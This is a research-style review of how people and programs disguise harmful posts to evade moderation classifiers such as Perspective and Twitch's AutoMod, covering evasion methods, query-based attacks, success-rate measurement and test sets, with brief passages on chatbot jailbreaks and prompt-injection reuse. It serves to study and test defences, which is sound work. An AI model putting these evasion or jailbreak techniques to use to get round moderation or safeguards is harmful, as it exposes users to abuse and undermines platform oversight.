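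Rusert and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of offensive tweets that a classifier labels offensive. They counted each combination of method, substitute and target as one attack, and report that half of the attacks lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points or more. Excluding the word list, there were 48 combinations, with drops of 11 to 46 points. Perspective, for instance, caught 68% of the tweets before the attacks and lost between 15 and 34 points. On a second set of tweets, every combination they tried lowered accuracy by at least 33 points, although the classifiers started at 82% to 99% and so had more accuracy to lose.

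When the substitute and the target were the same classifier, accuracy fell close to zero. An attacker who can practise on the real system therefore has a large advantage over one who practises on a similar one. Some of the measured drop in accuracy comes from tweets whose meaning had changed. Crowdworkers compared 50 altered tweets with the originals and judged, by majority vote, that 31 kept their meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it.

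They also tried a method from earlier research, adding the word "love" to each tweet, much like the friendly words in the toy example. This had no effect on two of the five classifiers and lowered the scores of the other three by 1 to 14 points. Training has evidently given friendly words some weight in real classifiers, but usually not enough for one such word to outweigh an insult.

Ordinary people use substitutes too, such as the checking tools that Chinese creators buy. But nobody outside Douyin knows how closely the tools match its classifier, so a text that passes them may still fail on the platform.

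### How many tries does an evader need?

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), turned this question into a mathematical problem. Their attacker can only submit messages and see whether each one passes. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who knew the classifier perfectly, which they considered unrealistic. A cost function gives each possible message a number, which is higher the less the message suits the attacker. A spammer, for example, would rather not remove the product's name. The attacker wants a passing message whose number is within a fixed factor of the lowest for any passing message. Lowd and Meek call the problem solvable if the number of queries needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, such as the words in the vocabulary. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weights as the toy example does, and demonstrated them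 on spam data.

A simple search shows why yes-or-no answers can be enough. Suppose a spammer has one message that passes the filter and one that is blocked, and they differ in 16 words. She submits a mixture that takes eight of those words from each message. Each result lets her narrow the search to half of the remaining words. After four submissions, she has found a single word whose replacement changes the filter's decision on the last mixture.

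*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a wider family of classifiers, in which either the flagged or the unflagged inputs form a region without dents or holes. The attacker again needs a polynomial number of queries and doesn't have to reconstruct the whole boundary between the two regions. So an attacker may need much less information to evade a classifier than to copy it.

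These theorems assume that answers are immediate, correct and free of consequences. On a platform, the delay alone can determine whether a person can carry out such a search. Bluesky's automated labels can arrive within seconds, so an evader who triggers them could make 20 attempts in a row in a couple of minutes. If the evader had to wait for Bluesky's reviewers to label each post as rude, 20 attempts would take five and a half months at the reviewers' typical pace. The evader also can't be sure that a post which stays up has escaped moderation, because somebody could still report it. Gilmer and colleagues add that a site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a forbidden image, which would end the search after one query.

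The number of queries can also be a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. Each page had to look the same as before and get past seven detectors that returned a probability. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, two specialists who used 320 queries, submitted its last attempt on day 42, whereas the contestant with 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' work because they include time spent waiting to see what rivals would do. The team with 9,982 queries had automated its submissions, so they probably took little human effort.

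The most useful figures for a human evader would be the number of attempts, the hours they took and the accounts lost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave a cost in money. In a talk on the work, they said that none of the papers had measured human effort.

### Which attacker should a test assume?

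Security researchers have long argued that a system shouldn't depend on its design staying secret. On this view, a test should assume an attacker who knows everything, because some future attacker might. The argument has some practical force for moderation classifiers, because if a platform uses a model whose weights are public, outsiders can compute its gradients from the first day. Even if the platform has fine-tuned the model, the public version is still a close substitute. Apruzzese and colleagues criticize most worst-case testing, but they agree that full knowledge is easy to acquire when a system is open. Rusert and colleagues rebuilt the three competition classifiers from their published descriptions and came within 1% of the reported scores.

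Disguises are also easy to copy. If one skilled person calculates a spelling that gets past the classifier and shares it, thousands of others can use it without knowing anything about gradients.

Gilmer and colleagues, however, argue that a security test should start from something real attackers do. They looked for a real product whose attackers had to keep their changes too small for a person to notice, as research on image classifiers usually assumed, and by 2018 had found no convincing case. They also point out that an attacker can simply submit an unaltered item and hope for a mistake. Some defences against tiny changes make this easier because they increase the model's ordinary error rate. A platform that used such a defence would catch fewer undisguised harmful posts.

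The best evidence about what attackers do comes from phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose detector classifies web pages by their appearance. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, which went to human analysts. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that seemed to be attempts at evasion. The attackers had blurred, cropped, or stretched logos, or changed the style of the impersonated company's name. None of this requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used some of these tricks for decades.

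But this sample could easily miss a gradient attack. A successful one might make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never reach the analysts. The researchers also selected pages by eye, and a gradient attack on an image can be invisible. They acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made a particular page. In the talk, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found only eight results for the relevant terms, but the database can include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

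Other work supports this but adds little independent evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that people had described as real-world cases, and one of its categories covers attacks that academics staged without malicious intent, sometimes against production systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using a gradient-based attack on computer networks. It describes simple changes made without querying the detector as the more practical threat.

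The players recorded on Roblox and the creators interviewed about TikTok worked by guessing, imitation and trial and error. This does not prove that no ordinary user of a social platform computes gradients, but it is a strong reason for a platform with limited testing time to start with those methods. White-box tests are more useful when a model's weights are public or when a developer claims that no change of a certain kind can fool the classifier.

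### When protection against gradients also covers people

A classifier is robust on a permitted set if every altered version in the set still scores at least *t*. This protects against a human evader only if everything she might write is also in the set. In symbols, the guarantee requires that

$$U(x)\subseteq A(x)\quad\text{and}\quad s(x')\ge t\ \text{ for every } x'\in A(x)$$

Suppose engineers improve the toy classifier so that every spelling within two letters of the insult has the full weight of +3. A white-box attacker who may change up to two letters now fails, and the platform can claim robustness to all such changes. That claim is true, but it doesn't cover three other methods the human evader can use. She can replace the insult with a harmless word that her friends have agreed on as a code, which still has a weight of 0, so her post scores 0.27. She can describe the person in a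 sentence with no weighted words, which also scores 0.27. Or she can keep the original insult and add the three friendly words, which still bring the score down to 0.40.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the same failure with handwritten digits. They chose the best defence available at the time, a model trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ignored that limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy for a person to read. The defence failed on every image. In another test, without using the model's weights, they drew a straight line across each image at a random angle and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

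A text classifier can look much safer than it is when a test allows only a narrow set of changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, but they allowed swaps only between words with closely related meanings and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could fool the model on 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. A developer could describe that as 98% robustness, but the figure covers only near-synonym swaps, and a reviewer who wanted to hide her opinion from the model could use sarcasm instead.

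The guarantee also requires that no version in the set gets past the classifier, and a failed attack can't prove that. A gradient search checks only some of the versions and can stop at one that only seems best. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that proved weaker than their developers had reported when other researchers attacked them more skilfully.

Making the permitted set larger would help, but the computer needs a rule for what belongs in it. Engineers can write a rule that allows up to two changed letters, but they can't list the code words a group of friends will invent next month. Gilmer and colleagues note that no known function can decide whether a change has preserved the content. An evader who obtained the classifier's weights could compare the scores of all the code words she had thought of. But a code works because her friends have agreed on it, and the weights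 contain no record of that agreement.

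## When does a disguised post count as a successful evasion?

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which in its simplest form is the share of disguised harmful items that the classifier passes. This simple rate would count a threat scrambled beyond recognition as a successful evasion, even though its target could never read it. The rate is informative about harm only if it also accounts for intent preservation, meaning whether readers can still recover the original harmful meaning.

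### Four rates from the same hundred posts

Suppose a tester has *n* disguised posts. For each post *i*, let *b* be 1 if the classifier passes it and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m* be 1 if the meaning survives and 0 if it doesn't. The share of posts that pass and keep their meaning is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,m_i$$

A post altered beyond recognition has an *m* of 0, so it adds nothing to the total even when it passes. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counts successes this way, but the language model it used to judge meaning agreed with people on only 60.7% of the posts checked. Answering "harmful" every time would have scored 81.3%.

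This rate still includes posts that the classifier would have missed without any disguise. The classifier in the earlier example misses 30 of 100 threats as first written and 50 after respelling. Suppose it caught 26 of those 50 in their plain form, and readers understand 20 of these 26 and 18 of the other 24.

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised post passes | 50 of 100 | 50% |
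| It passes and readers understand it | 38 of 100 | 38% |
| It passes, readers understand it, and the classifier caught the plain version | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| The same, as a share of the threats caught in plain form | 20 of 70 | 29% |

A researcher could publish any of these as the attack success rate. The last comes closest to what an evader wants to know, which is how often a disguise keeps a post online when the platform would otherwise have removed it.

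### Similarity scores and machine-made insults

The classifier's decision gives *b* directly, but a person or program has to judge meaning to find *m*. Programs that generate disguises try thousands of variants and can't ask a person about each one, so many use a similarity score. A language model turns the original sentence and the altered one into two lists of numbers, and the program measures how closely the lists match. It rejects any change that lowers the score below a fixed limit.

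Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, tested how well such limits work. The researchers, then at Amazon, ran 25 variants of published attack programs against three toxicity classifiers they had trained themselves. Twenty of the variants required a similarity above 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, but one of these still turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into one about "capable geeks". The insult was gone, so the classifier was right to pass the new sentence. The limit probably failed because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so a model represents them with similar numbers.

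Similarity scores can also be too low when a disguised post keeps its original meaning. If a seller replaces the name of a drug with the name of a vegetable, the model will score the new sentence as quite different from the original, although every regular customer understands it.

The attack programs produced 936,742 examples. Zhu and colleagues filtered them in four steps, and annotators judged a random sample of 200 after each step. Three annotators judged whether each sampled example was toxic, and three judged whether a person could plausibly have written it. Another annotator settled disagreements.

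| Stage | Examples left | Toxic, according to annotators | Natural, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After removing bad grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After removing text that models judged non-toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

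The filters discarded 72% of the raw output, but this overstates how many disguises failed, because about half of the raw output was duplicates. Annotators judged that about one raw example in nine had lost its toxicity, and that one in five didn't read like something a person would write. The grammar check is also a poor guide to human evasion, since people who respell words or drop letters often break grammar rules deliberately.

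Zhu and colleagues tested four moderation systems on the filtered collection and counted an attack as successful whenever a system passed an example. About 6% of the collection wasn't toxic, so a classifier that judged every example correctly would still have shown an attack success rate of about 6%. The best system, NeMo Guardrails running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, had rates of 8.9% and 7.3% on the two parts of the collection. The harmless examples could account for much of those rates, although this system also flagged many harmless comments. Llama Guard's rates of 77% and 67% are far too high to explain this way.

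### Models and people as judges

In the last filtering step, Zhu and colleagues kept an example only if two language models agreed that it was toxic. One of the models was only 76% accurate. Judging by the annotators' figures, around three-quarters of the 137,110 examples discarded at this step were toxic. This is a rough estimate because it depends on two samples of 200.

A model judge can have the same weakness as the classifier being tested. If neither model can interpret a code word, the classifier passes the post and the judge marks the post's meaning as lost. The tester then reports a failed disguise, even though the evader's friends may have understood it. A model judge is therefore most likely to leave the most effective disguises out of the count of successful evasions.

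Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's mistakes distort comparisons. They study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to do something its developer has forbidden, but the arithmetic applies to disguised posts too. Let *α* be the true success rate, *T* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *F* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the tester will measure

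$$T\alpha+F(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each. But the tester measures a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly failures counted as successes on the second. Similarly, a judge that reads misspellings well but doesn't know a new code would make respelling look more effective than code words, even if real readers understood both. Testers can look for this problem by having people check the judge's decisions separately for each type of disguise.

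Human judges are better placed to say what people understand, but their answers depend on what they see. Rusert and colleagues showed crowdworkers the original tweets alongside the altered ones. Anyone who sees "pandemic" next to "panini" can work out the connection, but a stranger who sees only "panini" may think it means the sandwich. This kind of comparison can therefore show that a disguise is faithful to the original without showing that a new reader would understand it. Asking whether a post is toxic, as Zhu and colleagues did, avoids that problem but can miss a change of meaning, because an insult that a program redirects from one person to another is still toxic.

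A closer test of intent preservation would be to show people only the disguised post and whatever surrounded it on the platform, then ask them what the post means. The participants should be the kind of readers the evader wants to reach. This is expensive, and it may be impossible for an outsider trying to study a closed group.

### How much disguise is too much?

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, by Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, measures detection and understanding on the same set of disguised sentences. The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. They kept only sentences that GPT-4o correctly classified as misinformation in their plain form, and had the same model pick out the six words that most influenced its decision. One researcher then altered one to five words in each sentence, starting with the most influential.

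Altering 20 sentences with seven strategies, at five levels of alteration per strategy, gave 700 items. Two strategies changed the spelling, one producing unknown words and the other producing different real words. The others used abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases, code words and sound-alikes.

Seven language models, released in 2024 and 2025, then did two tasks. In the first, each model judged three times whether a statement contained misinformation, and the researchers took the majority answer. In the second, which they used instead of asking readers what the sentence meant, each model had to reconstruct the words that the researchers had replaced. An answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

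The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each set of results. For understanding, the curve is

$$U(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(d-\beta)}}$$

where *d* is the number of altered words, *α* sets how steeply understanding falls, and *β* is the point at which it reaches 50%. They fitted a curve of the same type to detection. The two values of *β* show whether a disguise defeats the classifier or the reader first.

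GPT-4o-mini failed to reconstruct the meaning of disguised sentences well before it stopped flagging them. It took about 2.7 code words to defeat detection in half the cases, but only about 0.85 to defeat reconstruction. The second figure is below one because a single code word already brought correct reconstructions below 50%, to 40% in the raw results.

An appendix to the paper gives the detection threshold for code words as 3.7 instead of 2.7. The lower number fits the other results better. With the published slope, a threshold of 2.7 predicts that 87% of sentences with four code words would pass, while 3.7 predicts 61%. The researchers report 80%. Both thresholds are far above 0.85.

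Spelling changes that produced unknown words had the opposite effect. With five altered words in a sentence, GPT-4o-mini could still reconstruct most of them, but it also still flagged more than 80% of the sentences. Sound-alikes also stayed readable, and most models still detected them. The paper lists thresholds of 5.1 or 6.0 for many of these cases. These are upper limits set for the calculation, and they mean that the result stayed above 50% with up to five altered words.

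With code words, all seven models lost the meaning before they stopped detecting the misinformation. But when the new spelling was a different real word, detection by three of the models fell to half after three or four changes, while reconstruction stayed above half throughout. So for those three models, at least, the disguise could work without destroying the meaning.

The researchers propose finding an evader's best level of disguise by maximising *U*(1 − *D*), where *D* is the chance that the classifier flags the post. The next table applies this to code words, using the published curves for GPT-4o-mini.

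| Code words in the sentence | Chance of passing | Chance that the model recovers the words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| 1 | 7% | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |
| 3 | 61% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

By this measure, an evader whose readers understand no more than GPT-4o-mini gains almost nothing from code words. However, multiplying the two averages gives only an approximation. If half the posts pass and readers understand half of all posts, the product is 25%. But the true figure is 50% if readers understand exactly the posts that pass, and zero if they understand only the posts the classifier catches. A tester who has both results for every post should count the posts that pass and are understood.

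The study has other limits. Each curve is fitted to six points, each based on 20 sentences, so one sentence moves a point by five percentage points. Some curves fit badly, especially those for spelling changes. The writer altered the words that GPT-4o had named as the most influential, which an ordinary user wouldn't know, so the results may overstate how quickly detection fails. The study also didn't test disguised true statements, so models may have flagged some sentences because they looked odd, without understanding them. The researchers observe that models can detect a disguised claim without being able to reconstruct it.

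### When the readers know the code

No people took part in the reading task. The researchers acknowledge this and call for experiments with human readers. Their method is a reasonable imitation of a stranger reading one sentence containing an unfamiliar code word, but it is a much poorer guide to whether friends who had already agreed on the word would understand each other.

If every intended reader knows the code, *U* is 1 at every level of disguise, so the product in the table is just the chance of passing the classifier. An evader who uses three code words then succeeds 61% of the time instead of almost never, even though the classifier and the sentence are the same. In the paper's theory, *β* can be higher for a group with more shared knowledge, but the experiment doesn't measure *β* for any real group.

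The reconstruction task may also be too strict for readers who don't know the code, because a person can understand a paraphrase without guessing the exact words it replaced. On a platform, the video, the earlier comments and the user's other posts provide further clues, most of which are missing when a sentence is shown in isolation. In the interview *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024), a linguistics researcher says that readers can interpret sound-alike substitutes correctly from context.

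Yang and colleagues report that human readers recognised over 86% of the disguised harmful content in their tests, while moderation systems detected under 1%. Some disguises can therefore get past a classifier without confusing readers.

Readers' knowledge can also change how much harm a post does once they have understood it. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, studied toxic algospeak in 721,236 posts from climate discussions on Reddit. In the 13,780 posts that scored highly on their measure of evasion, readers in general could recognise a euphemism as a label for something else, but recognising it didn't make the post less harmful. Only readers with expertise could detect misused scientific jargon, and for them the estimated harm was 16.5% lower.

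The harm scores came from a language model, so they are not direct evidence of how Reddit users reacted, but they agreed substantially with experts' scores, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result for jargon is hard to reconcile with any definition of success that requires readers to understand the disguise. Someone who uses jargon to make a false claim sound scientific may want readers not to notice. A layperson who takes the claim at face value has been misled, while an expert who recognizes the tactic may dismiss it. Testing comprehension makes sense for a threat or an offer of drugs, because the evader needs readers to decode the message. For misinformation, a tester would also have to find out what readers believed afterwards.

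### One attempt or one evader?

Even with a perfect test of meaning, a success rate depends on how many tries the evader gets. If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try has a 20% chance of success, an evader who makes twelve tries has a 93% chance of getting at least one post through. A platform could truthfully say that its classifier stops 80% of disguised posts, even though almost every evader who keeps trying gets through.

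Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers had compared the two kinds of rate as if they were the same. In one study of chatbots, a new jailbreak appeared to beat an older one by 89% to 31%. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and used a second model to pick the most promising one, but had generated only one response per request with the older method. A method that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

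Repeating a request can make a disguise unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent them to the chatbot Llama 2 without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each, with the chatbot's randomness set high, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier study reported 31% with one response per request, though it used a different judge. A fair test of moderation should therefore give the plain post as many tries as the disguised one.

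Some reports give both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for an automated search for prompts that make a language model give harmful responses. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a successful one in most scenarios.

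The formula needs a separate *p* for each post, because an average can hide large differences between posts. All three collections below have an average success rate of 20% per try.

| Chance of success for each post | After one try | After twelve tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every post | 20% | 93% |
| 40% for half of the posts, none for the rest | 20% | 50% |
| Certain for a fifth of the posts, none for the rest | 20% | 20% |

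Real tries aren't independent either. Many classifiers always give identical text the same score, so resending it achieves nothing. Small variations on one spelling are also likely to fail together if the classifier has learned to recognise that spelling. An evader who notices what gets blocked may do better on later tries than the formula predicts. But the platform may suspend the account before the twelfth try, or the evader may disguise the message so heavily that nobody understands the version that passes.

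Evaders also learn from one another. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses a game in which players attacked each other with prompt injections, texts meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. Players who had received a successful attack used the same text against someone else within seven days in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.72% for failed attacks. If people on social platforms copy disguises in a similar way, an evader's first try may build on someone else's repeated attempts, and a disguise that works once may soon work for many people.

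Counting an evader as successful if any one of several tries works also increases the effect of a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed disguises. If its errors are independent, it will credit a success to 46% of evaders who fail all twelve of their tries. Testers can reduce this problem by having people read the version that the judge accepted.

The share of evaders who succeed also depends on how many keep trying. If each independent try has a 20% chance of success and every evader makes up to twelve tries, 93% eventually succeed. If half of them give up after one try, the overall share falls to 57%.

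## How do moderation systems score on fixed collections of disguised posts?

A fixed test set is a collection of posts that stays the same whatever the classifier decides. A tester runs every post through the classifier and counts how many it catches. The test is cheap, anyone with the collection can repeat it, and no platform user has to read the harmful posts. Testers can also compare several classifiers on the same posts. But the score depends heavily on where the disguised posts came from.

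### Ways to build a collection

The quickest method is to take posts that people have already labelled as harmful and alter them by a rule, such as doubling a letter or putting a full stop inside a word. The tester also has the plain version of every post, so they can count how many misses the disguise caused. The result shows how well the classifier detects posts altered by that rule, whether or not anyone on a platform writes that way.

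*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) borrows the software-testing practice of checking one function at a time. It has 3,728 short English items divided among 29 tests, each for a single ability. Five of the tests contain misspelled hate, for example with missing letters or with digits in place of letters. Others contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a quotation that the writer condemns. Each misspelled item has one kind of disguise, so a tester can see which kind a classifier fails on. A classifier that passes every test may still fail on real posts, which are often longer and more complex than most of HateCheck's sentences.

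For *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied 2,000 messages from real users and summarised the disguises as eleven rules for changing characters, words or sentences. They then used a program to apply the rules to other toxic messages. They assumed that a disguised message was as toxic as the original, so they counted a classifier's failure to flag the new version as an error. The highest error rates they reported for commercial services were 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. These are maximums, so they don't give the rate for a typical disguise.

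Testers can also collect posts that evaders wrote. The disguises and the sentences around them are then authentic, but there is usually no undisguised version to compare them with. Testers also find only the disguises they recognise, in posts that the platform has not removed.

### The first attacks on Perspective

Google's Perspective API was an early target because anyone could send it a sentence and see the toxicity score. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) showed that small changes to a word could lower that score. Writing "idiiot" for "idiot" in a comment about climate change reduced its score from 0.84 to 0.20. Putting a full stop in the middle of "moron" reduced another comment's score from 0.80 to 0.13.

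Gröndahl and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven published hate-speech classifiers and attacked them by adding typos, moving the spaces between words and inserting harmless words such as "love". All of the detection methods were fragile, and a combination of the changes also worked against Perspective. Rusert and colleagues later found that adding "love" had little effect by itself.

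In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) sent some of the published examples to Perspective again in 2022. The comment with "idiiot" now scored 0.88, higher than the plain version had scored in 2017, and the one with the divided "moron" scored 0.86. Two examples from other studies, which had once fallen to 0.07 and 0.27, scored 0.55 and 0.74. A site that flagged everything above 0.5 would have caught all four. The examples had been public for years, so these scores can't show whether the service had become better at reading misspellings in general or had only learned some well-known ones.

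Perspective is in service until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the published tests. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticises the service for updating its models without version numbers or disclosure, so two studies a year apart may have tested different classifiers under the same name.

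### How ANTHRO collected 600,000 spellings

Programs that misspell words by rule can produce text that no person would write. TextBugger, a 2018 attack program, imitates typing errors by changing or swapping nearby letters and can turn "dumb" into "dub" or "garbage" into "gabrage". Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, instead built ANTHRO, a program that looks for spellings people have already used.

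They started with 18.3 million texts from nine collections, including Reddit and news comments, tweets, Wikipedia discussions and search queries. They chose collections with a lot of offensive text because these seemed likely to contain altered words.

ANTHRO gives every word in these texts a code for its sound. It adapts Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, which keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO also recognises symbols that look like letters, such as "@" for "a", and can keep a word's first two characters instead of one, which separates "lesbian" (LE245) from "losbian" (LO245).

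The program then stores each spelling in a table under its code. "Dirty" and "dirrrty", for example, both go under DI630. To find variants of a word, it looks up the word's code and discards any spelling that differs from the word by more than a set number of single-character changes. "Dirrrty" adds two letters to "dirty", so it appears in the results only if the limit is at least two.

This process produced more than 600,000 variants. Spellings with different capitals count as distinct, because people sometimes use capitals to add an insult, as in "democRATs". The total doesn't separate deliberate disguises from typing errors or jokes. The method can also group unrelated words that sound similar, and Ye and colleagues mention that it treats "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other.

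### ANTHRO against TextBugger

Le and colleagues turned the collection into an attack with a program that found the word that most affected a classifier's score. The program tried the collected variants of that word, kept the one that lowered the score most, and repeated this with the next word until the classifier changed its decision. The attack requires a score from the classifier after every try.

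Le and colleagues attacked two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on three collections of toxic comments, hate speech and bullying. They defined attack success as the share of correctly labelled texts whose label the attack changed. They drew 200 texts from each collection and repeated the process three times. The first three rows below are averages of the published results.

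| | TextBugger | ANTHRO |
|---|---|---|
| Success against BERT | 83% | 75% |
| Success against RoBERTa | 79% | 85% |
| Success against both, after software had cleaned up the text | 66% | 74% |
| Share of its spellings of offensive words that appear in 34 million news comments | 7% | 56% |

The success rates of about 83% and 91% reported for ANTHRO in the abstract are for a combined attack that can also use TextBugger's changes. ANTHRO alone was weaker than TextBugger against BERT and stronger against RoBERTa, partly because this version of BERT ignored capital letters.

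The two programs differed more in how people judged their output. Le and colleagues took texts on which both attacks had succeeded and showed evaluators the original and the two altered versions. Some evaluators chose the version that better preserved the meaning, and others chose the one a person was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means everyone chose ANTHRO, crowdworkers' answers averaged 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for naturalness, and professional annotators' averaged 0.75 and 0.70. Each average comes from only about 50 judgments, but all four preferences are statistically significant.

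The evaluators compared ANTHRO's texts with TextBugger's, so their judgments don't show how many of ANTHRO's texts kept their meaning. If TextBugger turns "dumb" into "dub", another program can easily do better and still confuse readers. The evaluators also saw the original text, as the crowdworkers in Rusert and colleagues' study did.

A separate test on Perspective shows how much of the danger comes from the program's search for the best variant. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments and replaced some of the words with randomly chosen human spellings. Perspective's result fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the words altered, and to 0.82 with half of them altered. When the combined attack chose the alterations, it fell to 0.12. (Le and colleagues call this measure precision, but with only toxic comments in the sample it can only sensibly mean the share detected.)

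A user who copies spellings from other people, without seeing any scores, is closer to the random condition. They would probably alter the most offensive word instead of a random half of the sentence, so they might do better than the random test suggests. But the figure of 0.12 applies to an attacker who gets far more feedback than most platforms give.

In the same study, a small difference between two models greatly changed how often an attack succeeded. VIPER, another attack program, replaces letters with accented ones. It succeeded 99% to 100% of the time against RoBERTa but only 1% to 13% of the time against BERT, because the version of BERT in the test removes accents before processing the text. When the researchers removed accents for RoBERTa too, the attack succeeded only 5% to 17% of the time. Almost all of the original gap therefore came from accent removal rather than from how well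 either model recognized hateful language.

### NoisyHate: real spellings in borrowed sentences

Ye and colleagues used ANTHRO's spellings to build a reusable test set. They started with about two million public comments that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, had released with toxicity labels. After removing duplicates, links, emoji, special characters and any text that contained non-standard English words, they had 131,982 comments.

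A BERT model then identified the word in each comment that most affected its toxicity score. Ye and colleagues replaced only that word with a spelling from ANTHRO. ANTHRO tends to return words with repeated letters, so the researchers raised the chance of selecting rarer types of alteration. This produced 2,120 disguised comments.

Five crowdworkers compared each disguised comment with the original. They had to click on the altered word, then rate how well it could replace the original, considering both its meaning and its chance of evading a detector. Ye and colleagues removed comments in which workers failed to find the alteration. Of the 1,707 left, they kept the 1,339 that workers rated highly. Workers rejected more than 30% of the words with missing letters or special characters, but accepted 88.8% of those in which capital letters spelled out a second word, as in "repubLIEcans".

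With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the comments in their plain form and 67.2% in their disguised form, a drop of about a sixth. BERT caught a larger share of the plain comments than Perspective did, but only 55.7% of the disguised ones. A RoBERTa model caught the most plain comments, at 91.5%, but fewer disguised ones than BERT. The ranking of the three models on disguised comments was therefore the reverse of their ranking on plain ones.

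The comparison may favour Perspective. A BERT model selected which word to alter, so the test targets the words BERT depends on most, which may not be the words that most affect Perspective's scores. Jigsaw, which helps run Perspective, also released the original comments, so Perspective's training data may include some of them.

NoisyHate contains only toxic comments, so a classifier could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The cleaning also removed many comments that real evaders probably wrote, because these contain non-standard words. A program then put other people's misspellings into the ordinary comments that remained. The collection therefore tests classifiers on human misspellings, but not on how people choose which word to disguise or how they rewrite the rest of the sentence around it.

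### Twitch's AutoMod in a closed channel

Laboratory tests of a model leave out everything else a platform does to a message. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested a complete system, AutoMod, on Twitch, a live video site with a chat window beside the video. Streamers use AutoMod to hold back suspicious chat messages until a moderator approves or rejects them. The researchers considered the 43 largest platforms with user content and chose Twitch partly because an unlisted stream let them post hateful messages that only they would see.

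The researchers used three chatbots. The first sent the messages, the second recorded what an ordinary viewer would see, and the third received Twitch's notices of what AutoMod had held and why. The team set AutoMod's four discrimination filters to their strictest level and sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, so the researchers had to create 30 accounts.

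Some messages reached neither the viewer nor AutoMod's queue. Most of them contained specific slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch deletes such messages before they reach AutoMod. The researchers counted all of these messages as caught, so the results describe Twitch's chat moderation, not just AutoMod.

| Collection | What it contains | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages passed |
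|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 91% |
| DynaHate | Text that people wrote to fool a classifier | 41% | 59% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written hate, mostly without slurs | 7% | 98% |
| IHC | Tweets that imply hate without stating it | 6% | 97% |
| All four | | 22% | 84% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod caught 41% of the hateful messages but also held 41% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than a system that flagged 41% of messages at random. About 73% of those false alarms contained profanity.

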